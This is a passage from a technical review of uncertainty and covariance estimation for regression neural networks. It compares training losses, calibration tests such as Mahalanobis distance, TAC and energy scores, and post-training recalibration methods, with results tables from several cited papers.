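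Whether this matters depends on how much the mean changes across the neighbourhood relative to the standard deviation of the noise. One of the paper's test curves is y = |x| sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation |x| and 50,000 samples. If the inputs are evenly spaced from −5 to 5, ten neighbours span only 0.002. Near x = 4, the change in the mean then adds at most about 0.0002 to a noise variance of 16. With 100 samples, ten neighbours would span a full period of the sine, and the change in the mean would add about 8.

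Adding input dimensions has a similar effect to reducing the number of samples. If 50,000 inputs are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that holds ten of them has to cover 43% of the range in every dimension. The neighbours are then far apart, so any strong trend in the mean will look like noise. Subtracting a fitted mean from the targets first would remove most of the trend, but the labels would then depend on that mean and its errors.

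Two smaller effects lower the learned variance instead. The variance of ten equally weighted targets around their own average is, on average, 90% of the noise variance. The network also averages the square roots of the labels, which lowers the result further. For example, labels of 1 and 9 average to 5, but their square roots average to 2, which gives 4 when squared. With a flat mean, Gaussian noise and ten equally weighted neighbours, the two effects together would make the learned variance about 15% too small.

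The labels have a clear advantage over residuals because they come from the targets themselves and so don't shrink to zero when the network memorises the training data.

### How well the method worked

The first experiment was the two-output simulation in which the NLL and faithful training were unstable. Training with KL was also unstable, but training with the Wasserstein distance was smooth and accurate. Both of these methods used a covariance label, so the result is better evidence for the Wasserstein distance over KL than over the NLL and faithful training, which had to learn the covariance from samples alone.

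The remaining experiments used pseudo-labels. On sine waves with one output, the method found the mean and variance in fewer passes through the data than the other methods. On simulated data with 4 to 32 outputs, where the true covariance was known, it learned both the mean and the covariance for every number of outputs. With the NLL and KL, the mean converged slowly or diverged as the number of outputs grew.

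The strongest rival was a Taylor-based method from the group's earlier *TIC-TAC* paper, which derives the covariance from the slope and curvature of the predicted mean. It is far more expensive:

| Method | Time, 4 outputs | Time, 32 outputs | Memory, 32 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-based | 57 ms | 1,961 ms | 22,398 MB |
| Exact Wasserstein | 5.1 ms | 5.2 ms | 340 MB |
| Wasserstein bound | 4.6 ms | 4.7 ms | 340 MB |
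| Faithful | 4.6 ms | 4.9 ms | 340 MB |

The bound is only slightly faster than the exact distance, so the main reason to use it is stability. Training with the exact distance was very unstable on some real datasets.

For tests on real data, Shukla and colleagues took twelve public datasets, scaled every feature to a variance of 1, and predicted a random three quarters of the features from the rest. Two datasets show the pattern:

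| Method | Squared error, Parkinson | NLL, Parkinson | Squared error, power plant | NLL, power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 54.5 | 262.6 | 9.09 | 49.4 |
| Faithful | 0.29 | 57.0 | 0.61 | 24.1 |
| Taylor-based | 8.89 | 42.5 | 0.66 | 9.3 |
| Wasserstein bound | 0.30 | 21.5 | 0.61 | 11.3 |

Predicting the average every time would give a squared error of about 1, so the networks trained on the NLL failed outright, and beating them means little. Faithful training is a better comparison. Its squared error was within 0.01 of the Wasserstein bound's on all twelve datasets, as expected, since both train the mean on squared error. The new method's benefit is therefore in the covariance. Its NLL was lower than faithful training's on every dataset, often by more than half, and lower than the Taylor-based method's on eight of the twelve.

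Some of the Wasserstein bound's advantage over faithful training may come from the overall size of the variances. Jordahn and colleagues found that multiplying all variances by one constant corrected most of the poor NLL in their molecular task, and Shukla and colleagues report no scores after such a correction. But the Wasserstein bound also did best on all twelve datasets in a test of how well the covariance predicts some outputs from others, and a constant multiplier can't improve those predictions.

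The choice of features may also have helped. A random quarter of the features often predicts the others poorly, so the network can't predict much of the variation in the targets, and the spread among neighbours is close to correct. This can't explain every result, since the method also beat the Taylor-based one on the naval data, where its squared error was only 0.07.

The pseudo-labels worked less well for images. Shukla and colleagues trained ViTPose, a transformer network that locates the joints of a person in a photograph, and computed the neighbours from a compressed representation of each image. When they rotated or stretched a training image with a matrix R, they also changed its covariance from Σ to RΣRᵀ. Training on pseudo-labels alone did worse than the Taylor-based method, and they suspect that the compressed representation made the labels inaccurate. They got the best results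 by training with the Wasserstein bound for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, then switching to the NLL with the Taylor-based covariance. This combined the low squared error of the Wasserstein bound with the low NLL of the Taylor-based method.

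## Testing the whole covariance matrix

A network can pass every test of its individual outputs and still predict the wrong covariance matrix. In the earlier example of the runway's two corners, the errors each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, but the network predicts zero correlation. Each output's 95% intervals contain 95% of its targets, its PIT values are uniform, and its ENCE is zero apart from random variation, because none of these calculations compares one output's residual with the other's.

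The joint NLL uses both residuals. The true covariance matrix has determinant 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the predicted one has determinant 1, so the excess NLL is ½ ln(1 / 0.19) = 0.83. This is about the same as the excess from predicting a variance four times too small for a single output. The network's NLL is 2.84 and the best possible NLL is 2.01, but on real data only the network's NLL is known. Detecting the error therefore requires a test whose result for a correct covariance is known.

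### The squared Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, provides such a test. Write the predicted covariance as Σ = L Lᵀ, where L is the Cholesky factor, and define the whitened residual as u = L⁻¹ r. If the predicted covariance is right, the covariance of u is

L⁻¹ Σ (L⁻¹)ᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each component of u then has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. If the errors are also Gaussian with a mean of zero, the components are independent, and

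D² = uᵀu = u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²

The sum of the squares of d independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean d and variance 2d.

For the runway corner, the rows of L are (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Whitening turns the residual (2, 1) into (1, 0.5) and (2, −1) into (1, −2), so their squared distances are 1.25 and 5, as in the first example. With two outputs, the probability of a squared distance above D² is exp(−D²/2), which is 54% for the first residual and 8% for the second. The 95% ellipse contains all points with a squared distance below 5.99.

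Engineers who work with Kalman filters know D² as the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). They usually average it over many trials and divide by the number of outputs, so the result should be 1. A higher value indicates overconfidence and a lower one underconfidence, as with a single output. For 100 independent images and two outputs, a correct prediction gives an average between 0.81 and 1.21 about 95% of the time.

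The same distribution can serve as a training target. In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) added a term to the training loss that compares sums of squared standardised residuals from a batch of examples with a chi-squared distribution. They report better calibration than with the NLL alone in object detection and depth estimation, but found a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Their standardised residuals use a separate variance for each output, so the added term does not train the network to predict correlations.

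### Errors that cancel in the average

If the errors have a mean of zero and a true covariance S, the expected squared distance is tr(Σ⁻¹S), the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹S. Many wrong matrices give the right sum. Suppose both true variances are 1 but the network predicts 0.6 and 3, with no correlation in either case. The expected squared distance is

1 / 0.6 + 1 / 3 = 1.67 + 0.33 = 2

which is exactly right for two outputs. The network is overconfident about the first output and underconfident about the second, and the two errors cancel. The missed correlation of 0.9 also gives an average of 2, because the predicted matrix is the identity and the true variances add up to 2.

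| Prediction | Average D² | Inside the 50% ellipse | Inside the 95% ellipse | Excess NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| Variances 0.6 and 3 instead of 1 and 1 | 2 | 55% | 93% | 0.29 |
| Correlation 0 instead of 0.9 | 2 | 59% | 92% | 0.83 |

Testing each output separately can detect the wrong variances but not the missed correlation. The wrong variances show up in the 95% intervals, which contain 87% of the targets for the first output and 99.9% for the second.

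One remedy is to compare the whole distribution of distances with the chi-squared distribution, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Walker and colleagues advise doing this alongside every calculation of the average. It helps, but not much. The largest gap between actual and stated coverage is 0.13 for the missed correlation and 0.06 for the wrong variances. The test's critical value falls to the first gap at about 120 images and to the second at about 520.

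Valentin runs this test by converting each D² to its chi-squared probability, U, which should be uniform between 0 and 1. The paper also suggests folding these values at their midpoint, as for a single output, but that would be a mistake in a test for overconfidence. U already measures coverage, because a target lies inside the ellipse at level λ when U is at most λ. If the predicted covariance is far too large, U is close to 0 and folding moves it close to 1, so the test would wrongly reject the network as overconfident.

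### Whitened residuals

The whitened residuals contain more information than their lengths. Over a test set, the average of u uᵀ should be the identity matrix. The sum of its diagonal is the average D², so the standard Kalman filter check uses only that sum.

With predicted variances of 0.6 and 3, the diagonal entries are 1.67 and 0.33 instead of 1. For 100 images, each diagonal entry has a standard error of about 0.14 under correct calibration, so both are nearly five standard errors from 1. When the predicted covariance omits the correlation, the off-diagonal entry is 0.9 instead of 0, a difference of nine standard errors, since its standard error is 0.1. Both faults are therefore obvious with 100 images, which are too few for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect them reliably.

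The average whitened residual should be zero, which should be checked separately. Walker and colleagues simulated two outputs with true variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The predicted mean of the second output was off by 1.5, and its predicted variance was 3. The extra variance almost exactly offset the bias, so the expected average of D² per output was 1.05, and the measured average stayed close to 1. The average of u uᵀ also looks acceptable here, with diagonal entries of 1 and 1.09. But the average of the second whitened residual has a magnitude of about 0.9, which would be nine standard errors from zero with 100 images.

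Checks that average over all images can still miss errors that differ between images. If the true correlation is 0.9 in half of the images and −0.9 in the other half, a network that always predicts zero correlation passes every check on the average of u uᵀ.

### Chosen directions

Any weighted sum of the outputs can be tested as a single output. For a vector of weights w, the residual wᵀr has a predicted variance of wᵀΣw, and all the usual tests apply. In the earlier runway example, testing the sum and difference of two corner positions revealed the missing correlation. The natural sums to test are the quantities that the application depends on, such as the apparent width of the runway.

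When no such quantities are known, Valentin proposes using random directions. The method also works when the prediction is a cloud of points with no density formula. The tester projects the cloud and the target onto a direction and checks whether the target falls inside the central interval of the projected points. For a fixed test set, Valentin recommends drawing five to twenty directions per output in advance, testing each one, and correcting for the number of tests.

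In a monitoring experiment, Valentin instead drew a new direction at every step and combined the results in a running e-value. The tracking model followed a simulated robot but left out a drift in its motion. In 20 runs of 500 steps at each drift level, the monitor raised an alarm in no runs at half the standard drift, 3 at the standard drift and 9 at twice the standard.

Combining random directions in this way is a poor method for detecting correlation errors. With the missed correlation of 0.9, 90% intervals contain only 77% of the targets along the direction of the sum, but nearly 100% along the direction of the difference. These errors largely cancel when averaged over all directions, giving 89.5% coverage, so the monitor would almost never detect the problem. Testing each fixed direction separately avoids this cancellation.

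### Covariance calibration

The definition of variance calibration extends naturally to several outputs. A network is covariance-calibrated if, among all predictions with the same stated covariance Σ, the average of r rᵀ equals Σ:

E[r rᵀ | predicted covariance = Σ] = Σ

Multiplying both sides by a weight vector shows that the predicted variance of every weighted sum is also right within each group. The definition covers the size of the errors, their dependence on the stated covariance, and their correlations. For inputs that receive the same prediction, the matrix must equal their average noise covariance plus the spread of their true means around the predicted mean, which extends the rule from Foglia and colleagues for a single variance. The covariance doesn't have to be right for each input.

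Few predictions share the same matrix, so a tester has to group them into bins. Valentin suggests sorting by the determinant of the predicted covariance, which measures the size of the ellipse. Suppose the true covariance is I for clear images and 9I for hazy ones, and the network predicts 2I and 6I. The average D² is 1 for the clear images and 3 for the hazy ones, so an equal mix averages 2 and looks correct. The predicted determinants are 4 and 36, so sorting by determinant separates the two groups and reveals both errors.

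Within each bin, Walker and colleagues compare the average of r rᵀ with the average predicted covariance. They take a matrix norm of the difference, such as the square root of the summed squared entries, and average it over the bins to get the generalised uncertainty calibration error (GUCE). In their simulation, the GUCE was always worse for the biased network than for the true distribution. Much of this difference was probably sampling noise, because the biased network's two matrices differ in expectation by only 0.25 in one entry. They would have been equal in expectation if the predicted variance had been 3.25 instead of 3. Like the average distance, the GUCE can't distinguish a bias from a larger variance.

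Bins based on the determinant also mix ellipses of different shapes, because correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 give the same determinant. If a network always predicts the wrong sign and the two signs are equally common, both average matrices in the bin have a correlation of zero, and the GUCE does not detect the error. The average D², however, would be 19 instead of 2. Each measure detects an error that the other can miss, so it makes sense to calculate both.

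### Task Agnostic Correlations

Shukla and colleagues introduced a different kind of test in *TIC-TAC*. If a predicted covariance is right, it should show how to improve the prediction of one output once the others are known. Their measure, Task Agnostic Correlations (TAC), hides one output at a time and reveals the true values of the rest. For a hidden output i and revealed outputs o, the standard Gaussian formula gives the updated prediction

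ỹᵢ = μᵢ + Σᵢₒ Σₒₒ⁻¹ (yₒ − μₒ)

where Σᵢₒ contains the covariances between the hidden output and the revealed ones, and Σₒₒ is the covariance matrix of the revealed ones. TAC is the average of |yᵢ − ỹᵢ| over all choices of i, so lower is better. Shukla and colleagues also tried hiding several outputs at once and found that the methods kept the same ranking.

In the runway corner example, the residual is again (2, 1). Revealing the horizontal position raises the vertical prediction by 0.6 pixels, as before, and leaves an error of 0.4. Revealing the vertical position raises the horizontal prediction by 1.2 / 1 × 1 = 1.2 pixels and leaves an error of 0.8. TAC for this image is the average of the two errors, 0.6. With the correlation set to zero, the predictions would not change and TAC would be 1.5. Over many images, the expected TAC is 0.96 with the correct matrix and 1.20 without the correlation.

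TAC says nothing about the overall size of the covariance. Multiplying Σ by a constant c gives

(cΣᵢₒ)(cΣₒₒ)⁻¹ = Σᵢₒ Σₒₒ⁻¹

because the constants cancel. The updated predictions, and therefore TAC, stay the same. A network whose variances are all 100 times too small gets the same TAC as a calibrated one, although its average D² is 100 times too large. TAC therefore can't detect overconfidence.

TAC also measures more than correlation, because the updates depend on the relative sizes of the variances and the final errors depend on the predicted means. If the predicted covariance is diagonal, there are no updates, and TAC is the mean absolute error. This affects how to interpret the published comparisons.

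*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) considers correlations between predictions for different inputs, such as successive video frames, instead of between outputs. One of its measures is the correlation between a model's estimated correlations and the true ones. This measure requires known true values, and it similarly fails to detect some errors in size. A model whose estimated correlations are all half as large as they should be still gets a perfect score.

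### The Taylor Induced Covariance

Shukla and colleagues developed TAC to evaluate a new way of predicting the covariance, the Taylor Induced Covariance (TIC). They imagine a small random change in the input and ask how much the predicted mean would change with it. If the input varies in every dimension with the same small variance, a second-order Taylor approximation leads to

Σ ≈ k₁ J Jᵀ + k₂ T + K₃

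J contains the slopes of the predicted means with respect to the inputs. T measures the curvature of the predicted means. Its entry for outputs i and j is the trace of the product of their Hessians. The network learns the positive numbers k₁ and k₂ and the covariance matrix K₃ for each input by minimising the NLL.

For example, with one input and two predicted means whose slopes are 2 and 1, the first term is k₁ times a matrix with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 2. The approximation therefore supplies correlations that an ordinary covariance head would have to learn from residuals. But noise in the targets need not follow the slope of the mean. K₃ is meant to cover such cases, including noise around a flat mean. Shukla and colleagues describe the method as an approximation without theoretical guarantees.

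In their simulations, the number of inputs equalled the number of outputs and ranged from 4 to 20. They drew between 4,000 and 20,000 samples, depending on the number of outputs, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average NLL:

| Method | 4 outputs | 12 outputs | 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10.1 | 36.1 | 66.6 |
| NLL, full covariance | 8.2 | 34.2 | 67.2 |
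| Faithful | 8.7 | 32.4 | 69.0 |
| Taylor-based | 7.6 | 23.3 | 39.7 |

The ordinary full covariance lost its advantage over squared error at 20 outputs, where it requires predicting 210 numbers. The Taylor-based method kept its advantage, and its lead in TAC also widened as the number of outputs grew.

For real data, they used twelve public datasets, split into inputs and targets as in their later Wasserstein experiments, and the ViTPose network for locating body joints. The Taylor-based method had the lowest TAC on ten of the twelve datasets, all but the naval and Parkinson ones, and on the photographs:

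| Data | Squared error | NLL, diagonal | NLL, full | Faithful | Taylor-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 6.15 | 7.86 | 4.16 | 3.93 | 2.82 |
| Abalone | 2.54 | 5.49 | 3.28 | 2.96 | 1.83 |
| Naval | 0.56 | 5.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Parkinson | 2.32 | 8.56 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 2.54 |
| Body joints (ViTPose) | 8.22 | 12.95 | 5.80 | 5.93 | 5.23 |

(The paper says that the features in the public datasets had a variance of ten. Some of the errors are too large for that, so ten was probably the standard deviation.)

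About two thirds of the drop from 12.95 to 5.80 on the body joints comes from the diagonal network's worse means, not from predicting correlations. Neither the squared-error network (8.22) nor the diagonal one (12.95) predicts correlations, so the difference between them comes from their means. A cleaner comparison is between squared error and faithful training, which should produce nearly the same means. The learned covariance reduced TAC by 28% on the body joints and by 36% on the concrete data, but raised it by 17% on the abalone data. On the body joints, the Taylor-based method improved on the ordinary full covariance by about 10%.

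A more serious weakness is that Shukla and colleagues did not separate training data from test data. They argued that covariance estimation needs as many samples as possible, that earlier work had shown the NLL not to overfit, and that the comparison was fair because they treated every method the same way. The molecular networks of Jordahn and colleagues are a counterexample to the second argument, since their variances collapsed once the networks had fitted the training targets. Treating every method the same way doesn't make the comparison fair either, because a network that memorises every target has residuals of zero and a perfect TAC, so a method could score better by overfitting more. The results show only how well each method fitted its training data, so it is unknown how well the covariances would work on new examples.

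The method also requires a lot of computation because it needs second derivatives with respect to every input, and the work of computing them grows with the cube of the number of inputs. On their project page for the 2025 paper, Shukla and colleagues note that using only first derivatives or a smaller network could reduce the computation but would leave the underlying difficulties. In the paper, they describe training with the Wasserstein bound and pseudo-labels as accurate and less computationally demanding.

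### The energy score and the variogram score

Proper scores for several outputs can also reveal a wrong correlation by comparing two models. The energy score extends the CRPS to several outputs. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the predicted distribution:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X′ − X‖

The first term is the average distance from the prediction's draws to the target, and the second rewards spread. The score is strictly proper, and it needs only samples from the prediction, not a density. The variogram score compares differences between pairs of outputs:

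variogram score = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The weights wᵢⱼ are usually 1, and p is usually 0.5 or 1.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on the differences between outputs, so adding the same amount to every predicted mean doesn't change the score. Errors in the variances can also offset errors in the correlation. If two outputs have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.2. A prediction with variances of 0.1 and no correlation gives the same variance for the difference, and therefore the same variogram score as the correct prediction.

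Missing the correlation of 0.9 raises the expected energy score by only 4%, from 0.83 to 0.86, but makes the variogram score with p = 1 about nine times as large. If the true correlation were −0.9, missing it would raise the variogram score by only 13%, because the difference between the outputs would vary so much that the score would be large even with the correct correlation.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that the energy score does not deserve its reputation for missing correlation errors, which arose from small percentage changes in the score. They repeated the influential simulation behind that reputation, using two Gaussian outputs with variances of 1. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5%, the variogram score by 25%, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 175%. The Dawid–Sebastiani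 score is ln |Σ| + D², which is twice the Gaussian NLL without its constant.

Percentages are a poor basis for comparing these scores. If the same coordinates were in tenths of a pixel, the Dawid–Sebastiani score would rise by about 16% instead, for the same two forecasts. It is better to compare the average difference between two models' scores with its standard error, as for the NLL. Ziel and Berk used such a test with 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero. The difference exceeded about four standard errors at these forecast correlations:

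| Score | Negative correlation | Positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Energy | −0.5 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Variogram, p = 1 | −0.5 or below | 0.6 or above |

The energy score detected the error almost as well as the score based on the correct Gaussian form. Another experiment used errors in the mean, variance and correlation, each sized to add 0.35 to the expected NLL. The energy score detected all of them, though generally less strongly than the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score did not detect errors in the mean.

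*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reached a different conclusion with financial data. The energy score was generally worse than the others at distinguishing between models, and the variogram score with p = 0.5 failed least often to identify the correct model. With p = 2, the variogram score could separate models strongly but often gave the wrong one a better score. The disagreement with Ziel and Berk, who tested only p = 1, may come partly from the choice of p and partly from the different data.

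For a network that predicts a Gaussian, neither score should replace the NLL, which uses the covariance directly and was the most sensitive in the Gaussian simulations. The energy score is a useful addition because it can also detect when the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Ziel and Berk simulated three outputs, with a large peak always in one of them, chosen at random. The energy score distinguished this distribution from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, but the Dawid–Sebastiani score did not.

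### More outputs, weaker tests

All these tests become harder as the number of outputs grows. When Ziel and Berk went from three outputs to nine in the peak simulation, nearly every score became worse at distinguishing the true model from the wrong ones. Only the energy score still identified the true model reliably.

D² becomes less sensitive to an error in a single output as the number of outputs, d, grows. Suppose the predicted variance of one output is half of what it should be and everything else is correct. This adds 1 to the average D² however many outputs there are, but the standard deviation of D² is √(2d). An 80% chance of detecting the error takes about 16 test images per output, or roughly 30 images for two outputs and 1,600 for a hundred. Testing along random directions has a similar problem. If the predicted covariance is wrong along only one direction, the error in variance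 along a random direction is on average only 1/d as large.

Whitened residuals keep the faults separate, but there are more entries to check. A hundred outputs give 5,050 distinct entries, so testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false alarms for a perfect network. With 1,000 test images, a single whitened correlation has to exceed 0.06 to be significant, or 0.14 after a Bonferroni correction for all 5,050 tests.

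Searching for the worst direction is riskier still. With 100 outputs and 1,000 images, the whitened residuals of a perfectly calibrated network have variances that range from about 0.47 to 1.73 across directions. A tester who looked only at the largest variance would conclude that the network was badly overconfident. Binning makes this worse because each bin contains fewer images. In a bin of 100 images, with a true covariance equal to the identity, a perfectly calibrated network has a GUCE of about 0.24 with two outputs and 2.8 with the 28 coordinates of ViTPose's 14 joints. Simulating residuals from the predicted distributions gives a fairer reference value than zero.

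Choosing a direction before looking at the test data avoids most of these problems. Detecting a 10% error in the standard deviation of the runway's apparent width takes about 390 images, regardless of how many other outputs the network has.

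## Correcting the uncertainty after training

Engineers can often correct a network's uncertainty without retraining the network or changing its predicted means. They compare the predicted variances with the residuals on held-out data, whose noise the network has not memorised, and adjust the variances to match. The adjustment ranges from multiplying every variance by one number to training a new variance output. Conformal prediction aims only to produce intervals or regions that contain a chosen share of the targets.

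### One scale factor

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same number. This multiplies every variance v by a factor c, the square of that number. Let A be the mean squared standardised residual on the held-out data, the average of r² / v. Leaving out the terms without c, the average NLL after scaling is

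A / 2c + ½ ln c

Its derivative is −A / 2c² + 1 / 2c, which is zero when c = A. The best factor for the variances is therefore the mean squared standardised residual, and the best factor for the standard deviations is its square root. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) gives the same solution. Levi and colleagues' printed objective has a sign error, and minimising it would shrink every standard deviation to zero. With d outputs, the best factor is the average squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d.

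Estimating a single correction factor takes little data. With 200 held-out examples and Gaussian errors, the estimate is typically off by 10%, which raises the expected NLL by only about 0.0025 per output.

Levi and colleagues tested the method on a detector that draws boxes around objects in road scenes. They fitted one factor for each of the box's four coordinates on about 6,000 images and evaluated them on 1,500 others. The network had been overconfident, and the fitted factors for the standard deviations were between 1.1 and 1.2. ENCE was between 12.6% and 25.4% before scaling and between 4.7% and 8.4% after.

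Multiplying every predicted variance by the same factor c preserves their order and their ratios. In the earlier ENCE example, the network was overconfident when it predicted a small variance and underconfident when it predicted a large one, so even the best factor, 1.39, lowers the ENCE only from 22% to 19%.

Nor can a scale factor change a correlation, because c cancels:

cΣ₁₂ / √(cΣ₁₁ × cΣ₂₂) = Σ₁₂ / √(Σ₁₁Σ₂₂)

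In the runway example, the network predicts variances of 1 and no correlation for two corners whose errors have a correlation of 0.9. Its average squared Mahalanobis distance is 2, so the best factor is 2 / 2 = 1. Recalibration therefore doesn't change the network's predictions, and its excess NLL remains 0.83.

Fitting a separate factor for each output is a common extension. *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026), an astronomy paper, and *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) both do this. Separate factors would correct predicted variances of 0.6 and 3 when both should be 1, but they would leave every predicted correlation unchanged.

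Changing the correlations requires a matrix. One can replace the predicted covariance L Lᵀ with L M Lᵀ, where M is the average of u uᵀ over the held-out whitened residuals u. For the two runway corners, M would supply the missing correlation of 0.9. But M is the same for every input, so it can't help if the correlation is 0.9 in half of the images and −0.9 in the other half. The software library *netcal 1.3.6*, described in Küppers (2024), includes a method that adjusts the whole covariance matrix differently for different inputs. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022) reports that estimating covariances after training gave the best joint calibration. The detectors in that study were underconfident, unlike the one that Levi and colleagues tested.

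### Isotonic recalibration

Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases but can otherwise take any shape. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, used it to correct quantiles. For each level p, they computed the share of held-out targets that fell below the predicted p-quantile. If 80% of targets fall below the predicted 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. With enough held-out data, this guarantees quantile calibration. In tests on eight public datasets, the method reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight and that of a Bayesian linear model on six.

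However, isotonic recalibration applies the same relabelling to every input. For the network that predicts a standard deviation of 2.236 pixels for both clear and hazy images, it would produce the equal mixture of clear and hazy noise from the earlier comparison. The 95% intervals of that mixture still miss one hazy target in ten.

Levi and colleagues showed that standard deviations can meet the guarantee without carrying any information about the error. They drew the standard deviations at random, independently of the inputs, and recalibrated the quantiles on 6,000 examples. The result passed the quantile check almost perfectly, but they detected the problem with ENCE, the measure they proposed. However, on their object detector, where the variances did carry information, isotonic recalibration worked about as well as a scale factor.

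The recalibrated distribution is generally no longer Gaussian. As *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out, this is inconvenient for a Kalman filter, which needs a Gaussian. This recalibration also usually treats each output separately, so it can't correct the correlations between them.

Isotonic regression can instead map predicted variances to squared residuals. This would correct all four bins in the ENCE example, because the actual errors there rise with the predicted variance. If larger predicted variances go with smaller errors, isotonic regression can only map those variances to a constant, because it can't reverse their order.

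Jordahn and colleagues found that this version generally did not improve on a single factor for networks trained with the NLL and its variants. When the task was estimating age from photographs, it overfitted the held-out data and raised the NLL of the β-NLL network from 3.32 to 6.57. It helped networks trained with the faithful method on several molecular properties, apparently by making the predicted variances more uniform where they had been worse than a constant.

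### A new variance head

When the predicted variances rank the inputs wrongly, the remedy is to learn new ones. Jordahn and colleagues do this in a paper first titled *Practical Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They train a network on squared error, freeze it, and attach a linear variance head to each of several layers. They fit the heads by minimising the NLL on held-out data, so the variance can't collapse as it does once a network has memorised its training targets.

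Each head gives a Gaussian with its own variance and the frozen network's mean. The final prediction is an equal mixture of these Gaussians, so its variance is the average of theirs. Jordahn and colleagues also tested a single head that takes all the layers together as input.

The approach resembles the second phase of Nix and Weigend's training, but it uses the intermediate layers of a deep network and leaves out the final joint training. The main experiments covered 13 prediction tasks:

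| Task | Network | Training examples | Held-out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten properties of small molecules (QM9) | PaiNN | 110,000 | 10,000 | 10,381 |
| Age from a photograph (UTKFace) | ResNet50 | 19,284 | 2,410 | 2,412 |
| House prices (California Housing) | FT-Transformer | 13,209 | 3,303 | 4,128 |
| Release year of a song (Year) | FT-Transformer | 370,972 | 92,743 | 51,630 |

The baselines were a constant variance and four ways of training the mean and variance together (the NLL, natural parameters, β-NLL and faithful training), all rescaled on the same held-out data.

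### The same mean with different uncertainty

These experiments test directly whether equal means imply equal uncertainty. The table gives the results for U₀, a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero:

| Method | Mean absolute error | NLL before rescaling | NLL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 5.64 | – | −2.85 |
| NLL | 5.89 | 28.5 | −2.93 |
| Natural parameters | 5.96 | 20.2 | −2.98 |
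| β-NLL, β tuned | 5.48 | 30.1 | −2.86 |
| Faithful | 5.62 | 27.2 | −2.32 |
| New variance heads | 5.64 | – | −3.46 |

The constant-variance model and the new heads use the same frozen network, so their means are identical and the whole difference of 0.61 in NLL comes from the predicted distributions around those means. A variance that changes with the input can be worse than a constant one if it changes in the wrong way. Faithful training produced an equally accurate mean, but even after rescaling, its NLL was 0.53 worse than with a constant variance.

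A single head on the third of five layers had an NLL of −3.37 while predicting an ordinary Gaussian, so most of the new heads' gain came from how the variance depended on the molecule. Some of it could also come from the mixture's tails, which are heavier than a Gaussian's.

Rescaling was also essential for the photographs, where it reduced the NLLs of the jointly trained networks from 12–104 to 3.3–3.6.

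The new heads had the lowest NLL on 10 of the 13 tasks, and β-NLL had the lowest on the other three. The gains were largest on four closely related molecular energies. On the other six tasks where the new heads did best, the margin was often small, such as −1.96 against −1.94 for one orbital energy. On polarisability, the frozen network had a mean absolute error of 0.077, compared with 0.043 for β-NLL. A new variance head can't correct a poor mean, and its NLL on this task was −1.04, compared with −1.40 for β-NLL.

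Jordahn and colleagues then applied the method to the large molecular models UMA and AllScAIP, which are too expensive to retrain for this purpose. They used 10,000 held-out molecules and 10,000 test molecules from the OMol25 dataset, and repeated the experiment on three separate samples. Each model's mean was the same throughout:

| Variance | UMA NLL | UMA calibration error | AllScAIP NLL | AllScAIP calibration error |
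|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.290 | 0.209 | −0.354 | 0.186 |
| One head reading all layers | 2.07 | 0.105 | −1.59 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of separate heads | −1.36 | 0.133 | −1.94 | 0.053 |

UMA's mean absolute error was 60.7 in all three rows, but its NLL ranged from 2.07 to −1.36. The version with the worst NLL also had the best calibration error. This can happen if the calibration error compares stated and actual coverage, as such measures usually do. If one molecule in a thousand has an error of 100 predicted standard deviations, it adds 5 to the average NLL but changes coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. The NLL of 2.07 had a standard error of 1.93, so it varied a lot between the three samples.

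### Layers, features and held-out data

The choice of layer mattered a lot. For U₀, single heads on the five layers of PaiNN, from first to last, had NLLs of −2.94, −3.08, −3.37, −2.72 and −0.84. The head on the last layer did much worse than a constant variance. Using the mixture avoids having to choose a layer.

More flexible heads were harder to train. With the default penalty on the weights, a head that had a hidden layer and took all the PaiNN layers as input had an NLL of 5.64 for U₀, and the best of six penalties lowered it only to −1.72. The NLL of the mixture of linear heads stayed between −3.39 and −3.47 across the four weakest penalties, but the mixture failed at the strongest.

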